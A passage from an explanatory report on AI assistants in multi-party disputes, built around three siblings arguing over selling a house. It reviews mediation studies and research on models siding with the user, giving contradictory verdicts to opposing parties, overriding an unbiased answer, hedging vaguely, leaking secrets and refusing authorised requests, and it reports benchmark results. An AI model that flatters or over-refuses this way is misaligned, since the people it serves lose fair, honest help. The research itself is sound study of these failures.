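- Eliciting means asking the parties for solutions, summarising their ideas and asking how those would work.
- Offering means giving opinions and proposing the mediator's own solutions.
- Directing, which formed a separate group only in the custody study, means enforcing rules of behaviour, explaining one party to the other and supporting one party's ideas.

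They measured time in caucus separately. The table gives the main results, adjusted for other differences between cases, such as the parties' attitudes beforehand and whether anyone had ever called the police.

| More of this | Small claims, same day | Small claims, months later | Custody, same day | Custody, months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflecting | More reports that the other side took responsibility or apologised | No clear link | Fewer agreements, but parents felt better understood | Parents more able to work together |
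| Eliciting | More agreements | Fewer returns to court | More agreements, and parents felt better understood | No clear link |
| Offering | No clear link | Less satisfaction with the outcome | No clear link | No clear link |
| Directing | Not a separate group | Not a separate group | Parents felt less respected by the mediator | More hostile court motions |
| Caucus | Parties felt more pressure from the mediator | More returns to court | Parents felt more respected, but more hopeless | No clear link |

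The results on caucusing conflict most with common practice, because mediators often separate the parties when talks get difficult. Neither study found that this made an agreement more or less likely. In the small claims study, participants spent an average of 8% of the session in caucus. In that study's model, an extra ten percentage points was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of a return to court to enforce the outcome, though this estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 1.1 to 2.8 times. In the custody study, caucuses took up only 2% of the time on average, which may be why no later effect appeared. Parents who spent more time in caucus came to think better of the mediator but became less confident that they could work with each other.

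The result for directing matters for the design of AI assistants because chatbots readily explain to one person what another meant. But the directing group also includes enforcing rules and taking a party's side, and the study can't separate the effects of these behaviors. It also can't show which school of mediation is best, because about half of the parents had a mediator who described herself as facilitative, 2% had an evaluative one, and none had a transformative one.

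Neither study can prove that a technique caused a result, because nobody assigned cases to techniques at random. Mediators choose techniques partly in response to how the parties behave. They enforce the rules when parties shout, and those parties might have gone back to court anyway. The researchers adjusted for the hostility they could measure, but mediators may respond to signs of trouble that questionnaires don't record.

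The small claims study's measure of eliciting also creates part of the link between eliciting and agreement. The observers counted it as eliciting when a mediator summarised what the parties had agreed, or even handed them a written agreement, and a mediator can do these things only once there is an agreement.

The follow-up interviews in the small claims study reached only 114 of the 269 participants, and those who had felt heard by the mediator were more likely to take part. The observers recorded what mediators did but not how well they did it, so a clumsy reflection counted as much as a perceptive one.

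In a related Maryland study, *Impact of Alternative Dispute Resolution on Responsibility, Empowerment, Resolution, and Satisfaction*, Charkoudian (2016) used random offers of mediation in small claims cases. This design helps show whether mediation works better than going straight to trial, but not which technique a mediator should use.

### Quick settlements and lasting ones

In the custody results, parents whose mediators did more reflecting were less likely to reach an agreement in the session, but six months later they reported a greater improvement in their ability to discuss concerns and raise their child as a team. If the reflecting caused both differences, a mediator may have to choose between getting an agreement in the session and improving the parents' relationship over time.

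Charkoudian's explanation is that reflecting includes no problem-solving. A mediator who says, "You worry when he doesn't call," shows that she was listening to the mother, but the parents still haven't decided who has the children on Saturday. Reflecting may also bring out worries that make a parent less willing to sign an agreement that day. Those worries will still matter when a child changes schools and the parents have to revise the arrangement without a mediator.

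Waiting may do less harm than it seems. Only 48% of the custody cases ended in full agreement at mediation, but 83% of those with a known result eventually produced a full consent order, in which the court adopts what the parents have agreed. More reflecting didn't make such an order less likely. Mediators can also combine reflecting with eliciting. According to the Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*, parents were more likely to reach a personalised agreement when the mediator did both.

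In the small claims study, only 23% of the participants had a personal relationship with the other side, and reflecting had no clear link with any outcome measured months later. A landlord and a former tenant mainly need a payment plan that both will keep to, and asking them to work it out themselves may be enough.

The siblings need a decision about the house, but they will also have to deal with one another while their mother needs care. A mediator who pressed them for a sale date might get three signatures by the evening. But if nobody had asked Ana what she had given up during those years of care, the issue would probably come up again when the first care home bill arrived.

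## Why assistants side with the person who is speaking

Unlike a mediator, who hears from every party before suggesting anything, an assistant that Ben consults in private has only his account. It may take his side simply because he left out Ana's years of care work. But models also tend to favour the user when they have both accounts, most likely because their training rarely involves satisfying more than one person.

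### One user and one score

Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant in two steps. They first train it on example conversations, so that it learns to answer requests instead of continuing a text. In the second step, preference training, people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developers then adjust the assistant until its replies score well with the reward model. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that both steps assume a single user.

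The example conversations have places for the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies, but none for a second user. If the siblings wrote to one of the models that Yang and colleagues tested, all their messages would go in the user's place, each with the sender's name in front. The model can read the names, but little in its training has taught it that the people named may want different things from it.

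Preference training reduces approval to one number. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If reply A scores one point more than reply B, it has a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Suppose Ben asks whether his sisters are being unreasonable. The assistant could tell him that he has waited long enough, or ask where Ana would live after a sale. The scores reflect how much raters like each reply, but not how the first reply might harm Ana, because nobody rates it on her behalf. For HH-RLHF, a set of such comparisons from Anthropic, raters picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves.

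*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), examined three sets of human comparisons between replies. In HH-RLHF, the winning reply was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of an open platform vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. In all three, the two replies were most often equally agreeable, and the gap was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement, so the results don't show that raters like flattery.

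The results were less reassuring for the kind of claims people make in quarrels. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or a relationship, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. It was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Training on preference data can therefore make a model side with the user, but how strongly depends on who the raters are and what the developers ask them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even when a model is rewarded for agreeing with people who are right, it may learn to agree in general.

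Training on example conversations may matter as much as the preference training that follows it. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, started from two small Gemma 2 models that could only continue text, and trained them to answer somebody labelled "John" instead of "user". The example conversations alone made the models validate people and hedge far more, and preference training then added fairly little. When the researchers replaced "John" with other names, the models stayed about as sycophantic. Larger models may behave differently, but if the result carries over, an assistant leans towards Ben because it is answering him, and it would lean towards Carla if she asked next.

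Knowing about a user can make an assistant more likely to side with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. An assistant that remembers Ben's private chats could therefore begin the family conversation closer to his view than to his sisters'.

### Weighing three siblings instead of one

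Yang and colleagues also set out what an assistant with several users ought to do. It should choose the action a that makes this sum as large as possible:

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

U₁(a) measures how well action a serves the first user, including whether it respects her preferences and privacy. The weight w₁ is her priority, which someone outside the model has to set. The assistant can choose only actions that the rules permit. An authority rule stops it from satisfying a junior person's request at the expense of a senior person's conflicting one, and an access rule stops it from revealing private information to anyone who isn't entitled to it.

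An ordinary chatbot is the special case where one person has all the weight. The table applies the sum to the siblings, using invented scores from 0 to 10 for how well each outcome would serve each of them.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Carla | Total with equal weights | Total if only Ben counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 0 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| Sell when their mother needs a care home | 3 | 2 | 9 | 14 | 2 |
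| Keep the house for now and lend Ben money | 8 | 6 | 5 | 19 | 6 |

With equal weights, the loan scores highest. If only Ben counts, selling now scores highest, and he could expect roughly that advice from an assistant that served him alone. Selling now would also beat the loan, by 40 to 37, if the assistant gave Ben four times the weight of each sister. Nobody in the family chat would see those weights. The assistant can't sell the house, so the weights would affect smaller choices, such as which outcome it mentions first and whose objection it follows up. The British divorce mediator who kept returning to one outcome was steering in much the same way.

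Whoever applies the formula must still answer the hardest questions. A company can base its weights on its organisation chart, but the siblings have equal standing and no such guide. Their mother isn't a user, so the formula has no term for her. Someone also has to weigh Ana's home against Ben's debt, which is partly a value judgment. Ben mentioned his debt in confidence, so the rule of access makes the best outcome harder to reach.

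### A test with several users

Yang and colleagues turned simpler versions of the problem into a test called Muses-Bench and ran it on 26 models. It has three parts, all set in invented organisations.

In the first part, several people send the assistant instructions that may conflict. A chief executive might tell it to announce a halt to new model development, while an engineer asks it to post progress updates on his blog. The assistant has to decide which instructions to accept, giving priority to senior people and the organisation's goals, and then carry out the ones it accepts.

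In the second part, the assistant controls access to confidential information, such as a salary database. It must answer people who have permission and refuse everyone else, including some who pressure it or pretend to be authorised. In the third part, it schedules a meeting for people who are free at different times and may not mention all their constraints unless asked.

The table shows results for seven of the models, out of 100.

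| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised people | Scheduling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.1 | 86.6 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 67.1 | 82.8 |
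| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

GLM-5.3 had the highest average of the 26 models and Llama 3 8B the lowest. Eight averaged above 80, thirteen between 70 and 80, and five below 70. The strongest models of December 2026 are newer than any of these and may well do better.

Conflict between users made nearly every model less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2% of tasks correctly when the instructions were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted, while GLM-5.3 fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%. Removing the other users' requests didn't always help. When the researchers gave four models only the top-ranking person's request, two did better, one did about the same and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse.

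The scheduling task gives better evidence that keeping track of separate people is hard in itself. When the researchers reran it on the same four models with the same constraints, but with a single organiser who answered for everyone from their calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 points.

The privacy results show that an assistant can fail by leaking secrets or by not fulfilling authorised requests. Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping secrets fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had leaked something by the end of 36% of its conversations. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing but failed 55% of the authorised requests. An assistant could keep Ben's debt secret in the same unhelpful way, by refusing to discuss money with any of the siblings, including Ben.

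Having other people in the conversation made one model leak more private information and three leak less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked three times as much with others present as it did when alone with the person trying to get the information. The other three models in this comparison leaked more when alone with that person. GPT-5.2 leaked in 32% of those one-on-one conversations and in none where legitimate users were also present.

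The main limitation of Muses-Bench for the siblings' case is that every conflict in it has a correct answer. Yang and colleagues fix the ranking or the list of permissions in advance and test whether the model follows it. A high score therefore shows that a model can obey a chief executive over an engineer, but not whether it would be fair to three people of equal rank. One result suggests that job titles can influence a model even when they shouldn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points when the prompt gave the most authority to the person with the most junior title, while three other models were unaffected.

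The people in these tests were also simulated, by another language model in the second and third parts. They may not have behaved like real siblings, who interrupt, sulk and give one-word replies like "fine".

### How often models take the user's side

Researchers can test whether a model takes sides by describing the same conflict to it twice, once from each side. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ELEPHANT* with 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose writers the forum had cleared, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the viewpoint of the person at fault. They then asked 11 models whether the writer of each version was in the wrong. On average, the models said that neither writer was in the wrong in 48% of the pairs.

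In one pair, a daughter refused to help her mother after the mother called her "young and stupid". GPT-4o cleared whichever of them was the user. Google's Gemini blamed the mother both times. A model that behaved like GPT-4o could tell Ana that she deserves payment for her care work and tell Ben that she doesn't, and neither would know what it had told the other.

The 48% figure is hard to interpret precisely. The two versions of a story differ in more than the narrator, since GPT-4o wrote one of them and may have made the wrongdoer sound more reasonable. The models also had only two answers to choose from, so the only way to indicate that nobody was at fault was to clear both writers. On the other hand, the test misses models that take the user's side without explicitly clearing the user of wrongdoing. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are old as of December 2026.

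Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of differing stories by putting both parties' accounts in every prompt. They wrote 60 disputes over matters such as inheritance, loans, custody and overhanging trees. In each prompt, one account was labeled "My side of the story" and the other "Their side of the story", and the model had to answer "You" or "Them". Swapping the labels and the order of the accounts gave four versions of each dispute, or 240 prompts in total.

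The labels had a large effect on the models' preferences, though they should have had none. Christian and Mazor measured it in logits, the logarithm of the odds a model gives an answer. Labelling an account as the user's own raised GPT-4.1's support for it by 9.34 logits on average, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 11,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the shift was 16.10 logits. These figures measure how strongly the labels moved the models' preferences, not how often their verdicts changed. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 favoured the other party in a minority. Missing information can't explain the effect of the labels, because the models had the other party's account too.

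Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which side was the user's, or to imagine that it didn't know, reduced its bias towards the user but didn't eliminate it. When the prompt told it not to be biased in the user's favour, it became biased against the user.

The remedy that worked better was to keep the information from the model altogether. It has three steps:

1. A fresh copy of the model receives both accounts under neutral names, such as "Person D" and "Person Q", with nothing to show which is the user's.
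2. The copy decides which side it supports.
3. The original model sees that decision and then answers the user.

GPT-4.1 followed its copy's decision 79% of the time, and its bias shrank substantially. But it followed the copy more often when the decision favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Christian and Mazor conclude that some of the sycophancy was intentional, since the model had an unbiased answer and overrode it. They had to prepare the neutral versions themselves, because the models rarely consulted a copy unprompted and often gave it too little information when they did.

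In the family chat, an assistant could use the same method by giving a copy of itself all three siblings' accounts without saying who asked the question. The method wouldn't help in Ben's private chat, which contains only his account. It also wouldn't make the assistant a mediator, since the copy would still decide who is right.

Tests like these use set questions, but Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked at real conversations. The company took a sample of 1 million from March and April 2026 and used an automatic classifier to find about 38,000 in which people wanted advice on their own lives. It judged 9% of these conversations sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships. Often Claude had agreed that the other person was in the wrong when it had heard only the user's account.

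Part of the reason may be that users argue back. They did so in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral, especially when it has heard only one side, though the difference may instead arise because people argue more in the kinds of dispute where Claude is sycophantic anyway. If Anthropic is right, Ben could get the answer he wants by objecting to the first one.

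Anthropic then tried to train Claude out of this habit. It collected the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and created artificial conversations about relationships in which people did these things. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

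Anthropic tested the result by having the new models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as though the new models had written the earlier replies. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with their previous replies. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

It is unknown how much of this improvement came from the new training data, because Opus 4.7 differed from its predecessor in many other ways and Anthropic reports no otherwise identical model trained without the data. The grading was also done by Claude models. The result does show that a developer can lower the rate from one model to the next.

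Many people will see more side-taking than the research suggests, because researchers mostly test models through an API, the connection software developers use, rather than through a chat interface. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave the ELEPHANT questions to four assistants both ways. The table shows how often the answers were sycophantic, averaged over four kinds of sycophancy.

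| Assistant | Through the API | In the consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek reversed the usual pattern mainly because of its results on the paired stories. It cleared both writers in 82.3% of pairs through the API but in only 43.0% in its consumer product. ChatGPT cleared both writers 24 points more often in its consumer product. Consumer products add hidden instructions that may ask for a warm and supportive tone, which could explain the usual pattern, but Klem and Peters couldn't test that. They also found that clearing both sides remained common in models from 2026.

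### What one-sided support does to the user

Siding with Ben could do harm, because experiments suggest that people take such support as more than politeness. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that sycophantic advice made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. It also reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the users mentioned manipulating someone.

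After an evening with an agreeable assistant, Ben would return to the family chat more certain about selling the house and less inclined to ask Ana what she needs. If his sisters had each spent an evening the same way, all three siblings would be further from a settlement, even though none of them had learned anything new about the house.

The effect may extend beyond a single quarrel. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim et al., 2026) compared an AI that supported users' views with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking a side. The neutral AI didn't argue with users either, so the harm described in the title comes from active agreement, and an assistant could avoid it without contradicting anyone.

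Users may not want as much agreement as they get. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) asked about 1,000 people to rate AI replies to conflicts at work and in private life, ranging from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell once the AI began to flatter. But in conflicts over personal relationships, people rated the most flattering replies as warmer than the less extreme sycophantic ones. The scenarios were also invented, and someone in a real argument with her sister may be slower to notice that the assistant is flattering her.

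Yu and Rau also had ten models from 2026 respond to 20 real conflicts. The replies were more sycophantic in personal conflicts than in work ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic of the ten, and GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were the most.

### When everyone is in the conversation

The same tendency that leads an assistant to take Ben's side in private may make it vague in the siblings' shared chat, because all three would notice if it agreed with each of them in turn.

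This is an inference, because no published test appears to put two users with opposed interests in the same conversation and measure whom the assistant favours or how clearly it states their disagreement. Three come close. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) frames its questions as a bet, so that siding with the user explicitly means somebody else loses. That matches the siblings' opposed interests, but the other person isn't a second user whom the model also has to please. Christian and Mazor's prompts contain both parties' accounts but come from only one of them. Muses-Bench has several users, but its rules settle every conflict.

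There is indirect evidence that assistants avoid conflict by being vague. Cheng and colleagues count hedging in place of clear guidance as sycophancy because it spares the user's feelings. On their general advice questions, models were indirect 84% of the time and people 21%. Klem and Peters found that all four assistants were more indirect in the consumer product, Claude by 31 points. A test that demands a one-word verdict can't detect this habit, because a model that has to choose between "You" and "Them" picks the user, while one that may write a paragraph can avoid choosing.

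Research on debates between AI agents suggests the same thing. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines sycophancy in such a debate as agreeing so readily that harmony takes priority over the task, as when an agent drops a correct answer to match the others. But the agents in a debate aren't users whom the model was trained to please.

An assistant might also keep taking sides in a group. If it leans towards whoever it is answering, as Sun and colleagues' results suggest, it would favour the sibling who asked the last question. It can do this even with a vague reply. If Ben asks where things stand, a cheerful reply about the valuation offends nobody and moves the family closer to the sale he wants. Having Ana ask the same question and comparing the two replies, a form of swap test, would expose the bias.

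The assistant might instead side with the majority, since two of the three siblings want to sell. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested how models respond to being outnumbered. A model gave its view on a moral dilemma, read arguments from three copies of itself and then answered again. The five more capable models became surer of their first answer even when two of the three copies disagreed, and some gave way only when all three disagreed. The two less capable models lost confidence with each additional copy that disagreed. The models were giving their own opinions, so the study can't show how an assistant would treat a minority among its users, but it suggests that capable models don't simply follow the majority.

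In another experiment, Wang and Koch gave models a position the models hadn't favoured and told them it was their own previous answer. GPT-4o adopted it about 90% of the time, and five newer models did so between 12% and 42% of the time. An assistant that remembers telling Ben in private that he was right may therefore stick to that verdict in the family chat, where his sisters don't know about it.

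Vagueness is probably the hardest of these possibilities for the siblings to notice. Ana would object if the assistant openly backed Ben or announced that she had lost the vote. She has less reason to object when it says they all want what's best for their mother, because that is true.

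## When to step in: tests on simulated disputes

An assistant has to decide whether to say anything about a disagreement before it can be clear or vague about it. A chatbot with one user rarely faces that choice, because the user has just asked it something. In the siblings' chat, most messages are for another sibling, so the assistant has to decide after each one whether to reply. Mao, Ting and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-User Chat Assistant (MUCA)*, write that a chatbot in a group has to decide what to say, when to respond and whom to answer.

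The three answers depend on one another. Just after Ana writes "fine", it would help Carla to be reminded that nobody has agreed to a sale. An hour later it may be too late, because Carla has rung an estate agent. If the assistant gave the reminder before Ana replied, it would be guessing at an objection she hadn't made.

Researchers have mostly tested this choice by having language models play the parties to a dispute. This lets them run the same dispute with and without a mediator, which is impossible with real people.

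### How SoCRATES stages a dispute

*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, June 2026) is the broadest of these tests. An AI agent searched the web for documented real disputes in eight fields, including healthcare, business and law, and GPT-5.4 rewrote each one as a scenario with invented names. One scenario is based on the plan to close Mount Sinai Beth Israel, a hospital in New York. In it, a hospital operator losing over $100 million a year negotiates with a state regulator about emergency care in the area, money for a neighbouring hospital, staff jobs, and whether the operator's chief executive should apologise for cutting services early. Each topic has a short list of options.

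Each party also has private instructions that give its objective, its fallback if the talks fail, its opening stance on each topic, and 100 points divided among the topics by how much each matters to it. The mediator sees the background, the topics and the conversation, but not the private instructions, so it would have to work out from Ben's messages that he needed cash soon.

DeepSeek-V3.2 played all the disputants. They spoke in a fixed order until they all announced an agreement, one of them walked away, or they had used up 100 turns. Yun and colleagues ran each scenario three times without a mediator and kept it only if all three attempts failed. They collected 40 scenarios this way, five from each field. Then they varied one thing at a time:

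- The parties were competing, avoiding or accommodating, in the sense of Thomas and Kilmann's questionnaire.
- A third party joined the original two.
- The background history became five times as long.
- Both parties were calm, both were quick to react, or there was one of each.
- The parties had American, Chinese or Korean cultural profiles, in six pairings.

With the unchanged version, this makes 15 conditions, or 600 conversations for each mediator. Each conversation has a matching one without a mediator. Since only one thing changes at a time, a drop in a mediator's score points to the change it can't handle.

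After every turn, the mediator decided whether to speak. It was instructed to step in if the talks had stalled, tempers were rising, someone had asked a question or it could clear up confusion. It was to stay out if the conversation was flowing well or if it was unsure. The siblings' conversation about the valuation was flowing well, so an assistant with these instructions could easily have stayed silent after Ana said "fine".

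### The three scores

A judge, which was also DeepSeek-V3.2, rates the parties' agreement on each topic from 1 to 5. Yun and colleagues convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and average them over the topics. The result is the consensus score S, which they can calculate for any turn. The main measure is consensus gain, the share of the disagreement left without a mediator that disappears when one is present:

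Consensus gain = (S with mediator − S without mediator) / (1 − S without mediator) × 100

Suppose the siblings' dispute ended with these invented ratings.

| Topic | Without a mediator | With a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to sell | 2 | 4 |
| When | 2 | 3 |
| Whether Ana is paid | 3 | 3 |
| How much their mother's wish counts | 1 | 2 |
| Consensus score S | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A rating of 1 converts to 0, a 2 to 0.25, a 3 to 0.5, and so on. Without a mediator, the siblings score 0.25, which is 0.75 short of full agreement. With the mediator, their score rises by 0.25, so the consensus gain is 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%. A negative gain would mean that the siblings ended up further apart than they would have on their own.

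The measure of timing, called intervention timeliness, starts a clock whenever S falls by at least 0.1 from one turn to the next. If the mediator first speaks d turns later, it scores:

Timeliness = (1 − d / 10) × 100

Suppose Ben offered to wait a year and then withdraws the offer, so that the rating for "when" falls from 4 to 2. That lowers S by 0.125, which is enough to start the count of turns. An assistant that speaks two turns later scores 80, and one that says nothing for ten turns scores 0.

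Intervention effectiveness compares S just before a remark with S five turns after it:

Effectiveness = (S after − S before) / (1 − S before) × 100

If S rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the remark scores 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%.

Timeliness is the weakest of the three measures. A mediator that talks all the time will score close to 100, because it never leaves a drop in agreement unanswered for long. The clock also starts only when agreement visibly falls. Ana's "fine" would probably leave S where it was or raise it, so an assistant would lose no points for ignoring it. (Consensus gain has a related problem, since any score for agreement can reward smoothing over.)

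### Frequent and useful interventions

The table shows the average results for the eight mediators over all 15 conditions.

| Mediator | Turns on which it spoke | Timeliness | Effectiveness | Consensus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.6% | 79.9 | 24.6 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.6% | 80.9 | 24.6 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.1% | 75.8 | 23.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.8% | 76.4 | 24.6 | 30.7 |
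| Gemma 4 26B | 16.4% | 79.0 | 18.1 | 21.0 |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 14.6% | 72.0 | 19.2 | 20.4 |
| Solar Pro 3 | 32.3% | 84.6 | 16.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.1% | 84.6 | 19.7 | 15.7 |

The best mediator removed only about a third of the disagreement. But all eight mediators were small or open models, and the leading models of December 2026 may do considerably better. The averages also include the conditions that Yun and colleagues deliberately made hard. On the unchanged scenarios, the mediators scored between 24.5 and 55.8, with Qwen3-235B scoring highest. Those higher scores may be slightly too high, because some scenarios probably passed the selection by bad luck and might have ended in agreement on a fourth attempt without a mediator.

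Solar Pro 3 and Qwen3-30B spoke most often and had the best scores for timeliness, yet they achieved the smallest gains in consensus. In transactional disputes, Qwen3-30B left the parties slightly further apart than they were without it. Nemotron spoke least and also did badly. The four best mediators all made more effective remarks, but this is partly true by definition, because effectiveness and consensus gain both measure rises in the same score.

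The kind of dispute made as much difference as the choice of mediator. Averaged over the eight mediators, consensus gain was 41.3 in transactional disputes and 35.6 in healthcare, but only 19.0 in legal disputes and 16.6 in disputes inside organisations. Many earlier tests used buyer-seller bargaining, so they probably overstated how well AI mediators handle other disputes. None of the eight fields covers families, so it's unclear where in this range the siblings' dispute would fall.

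Consensus gain fell for all three conflict styles compared with the unchanged scenarios. Mediators lost 18.9 to 64.1 points when the parties were competing, 13.8 to 66.8 points when they were accommodating, and less when they were avoiding. The drop with accommodating parties is more surprising than the drop with competing ones, because accommodating parties ought to be easy to bring together.

The formula may explain part of this. Accommodating parties can agree on much without help, which leaves a mediator little to add and makes small losses look large. If S is 0.9 without a mediator and 0.8 with one, the consensus gain is −0.1 / 0.1, or −100%. The same loss from a starting point of 0.5 would be −20%. A mediator can also do real harm in these disputes by reopening a question that one party was content to concede.

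The best time to speak also varied. When the parties had difficult conflict styles or short tempers, remarks had the most effect early, before positions hardened. When there were three parties or a long history, remarks had more effect later, when a summary could connect what had been said. The siblings' dispute has both three parties and a long history, which suggests letting each of them speak before summing up, unless they start shouting. Adding a third party hurt the performance of GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 as mediators far more than that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B.

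### What other tests count as success

Three other tests use simulated disputes but define success differently, so their scores aren't comparable with consensus gain.

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared two mediators built on GPT-4.1 in six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School, with Claude Sonnet 4 playing the parties. The main measure was the change in average agreement between the first ten turns and the last ten. The generic mediator had simple instructions on when and how to speak. The "socially intelligent" one looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication. If the need to speak seemed urgent enough, it came up with three possible strategies, rated them and based its reply on the best one.

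Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, started with 330 real civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. DeepSeek-V3 played the parties and the mediator. A mediation succeeded if every party accepted the final proposal. A judge model also rated how far the parties agreed and how likely they were to end up in court, and the parties rated their own satisfaction. The mediation followed five fixed stages, so the test provides little evidence about when to step in.

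In *CC-MEDIATION* (September 2026), Lee, Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations between people from different countries, such as a Cypriot and a Singaporean who disagree about what makes a good neighbour. They count mediation as successful if a speaker moves up a six-stage scale of intercultural sensitivity, which runs from not noticing cultural differences to being at home in more than one culture. They score timing separately, by whether the model picks the exact turn at which the conflict breaks out.

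| Test | Does the mediator choose when to speak? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Yes, after every turn | Less disagreement than without a mediator |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, after every turn | More agreement at the end than at the start |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Every party accepts the proposal |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes, one turn out of about ten | The exact turn, and a more accepting attitude |

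The same conversation can count as a success under one of these definitions and not the other. If Ana gave in and accepted a sale, Chen and colleagues would record a success, but Yun and colleagues would do so only if she wouldn't have given in without the intervention. Neither definition takes into account whether she understood what she was accepting.

Two of the tests also varied the parties' conflict styles. The first three numeric columns show the change in agreement, in percentage points, that Liu and colleagues measured. The last column shows how often all parties accepted the proposal in Chen and colleagues' simulations.

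| Style of all parties | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 82% |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 | 11% |
| Avoiding | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 37% |
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 | 97% |

The socially intelligent mediator added almost four points compared with no mediator when the parties were competing, and about as much when they were accommodating. Its lead over the generic mediator was largest with competing parties. When the parties were avoiding, both mediators did worse than no mediator. Each figure comes from 30 conversations, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The drop for avoiding parties still deserves attention because that case is closest to Ana's.

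Liu and colleagues had told the avoiding parties to sidestep contentious topics and settle the easy ones first. The lower score may mean that the mediators interrupted people who were making good progress. It may also mean that the mediators brought up the topics the parties were sidestepping and so revealed a disagreement that already existed. The averages are consistent with both explanations.

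The conversations give some support to the second reading. A judge model rated how well each of the mediator's remarks addressed the problem at hand, and these ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement improved afterwards. Agreement often fell right after a good remark. Liu and colleagues found that competing parties sometimes rejected even sensible suggestions. They also describe "constructive friction", in which a mediator gets the parties to spell out preferences that conflict. They expect this to lead to sturdier agreements later, but the simulations end too early to test this.

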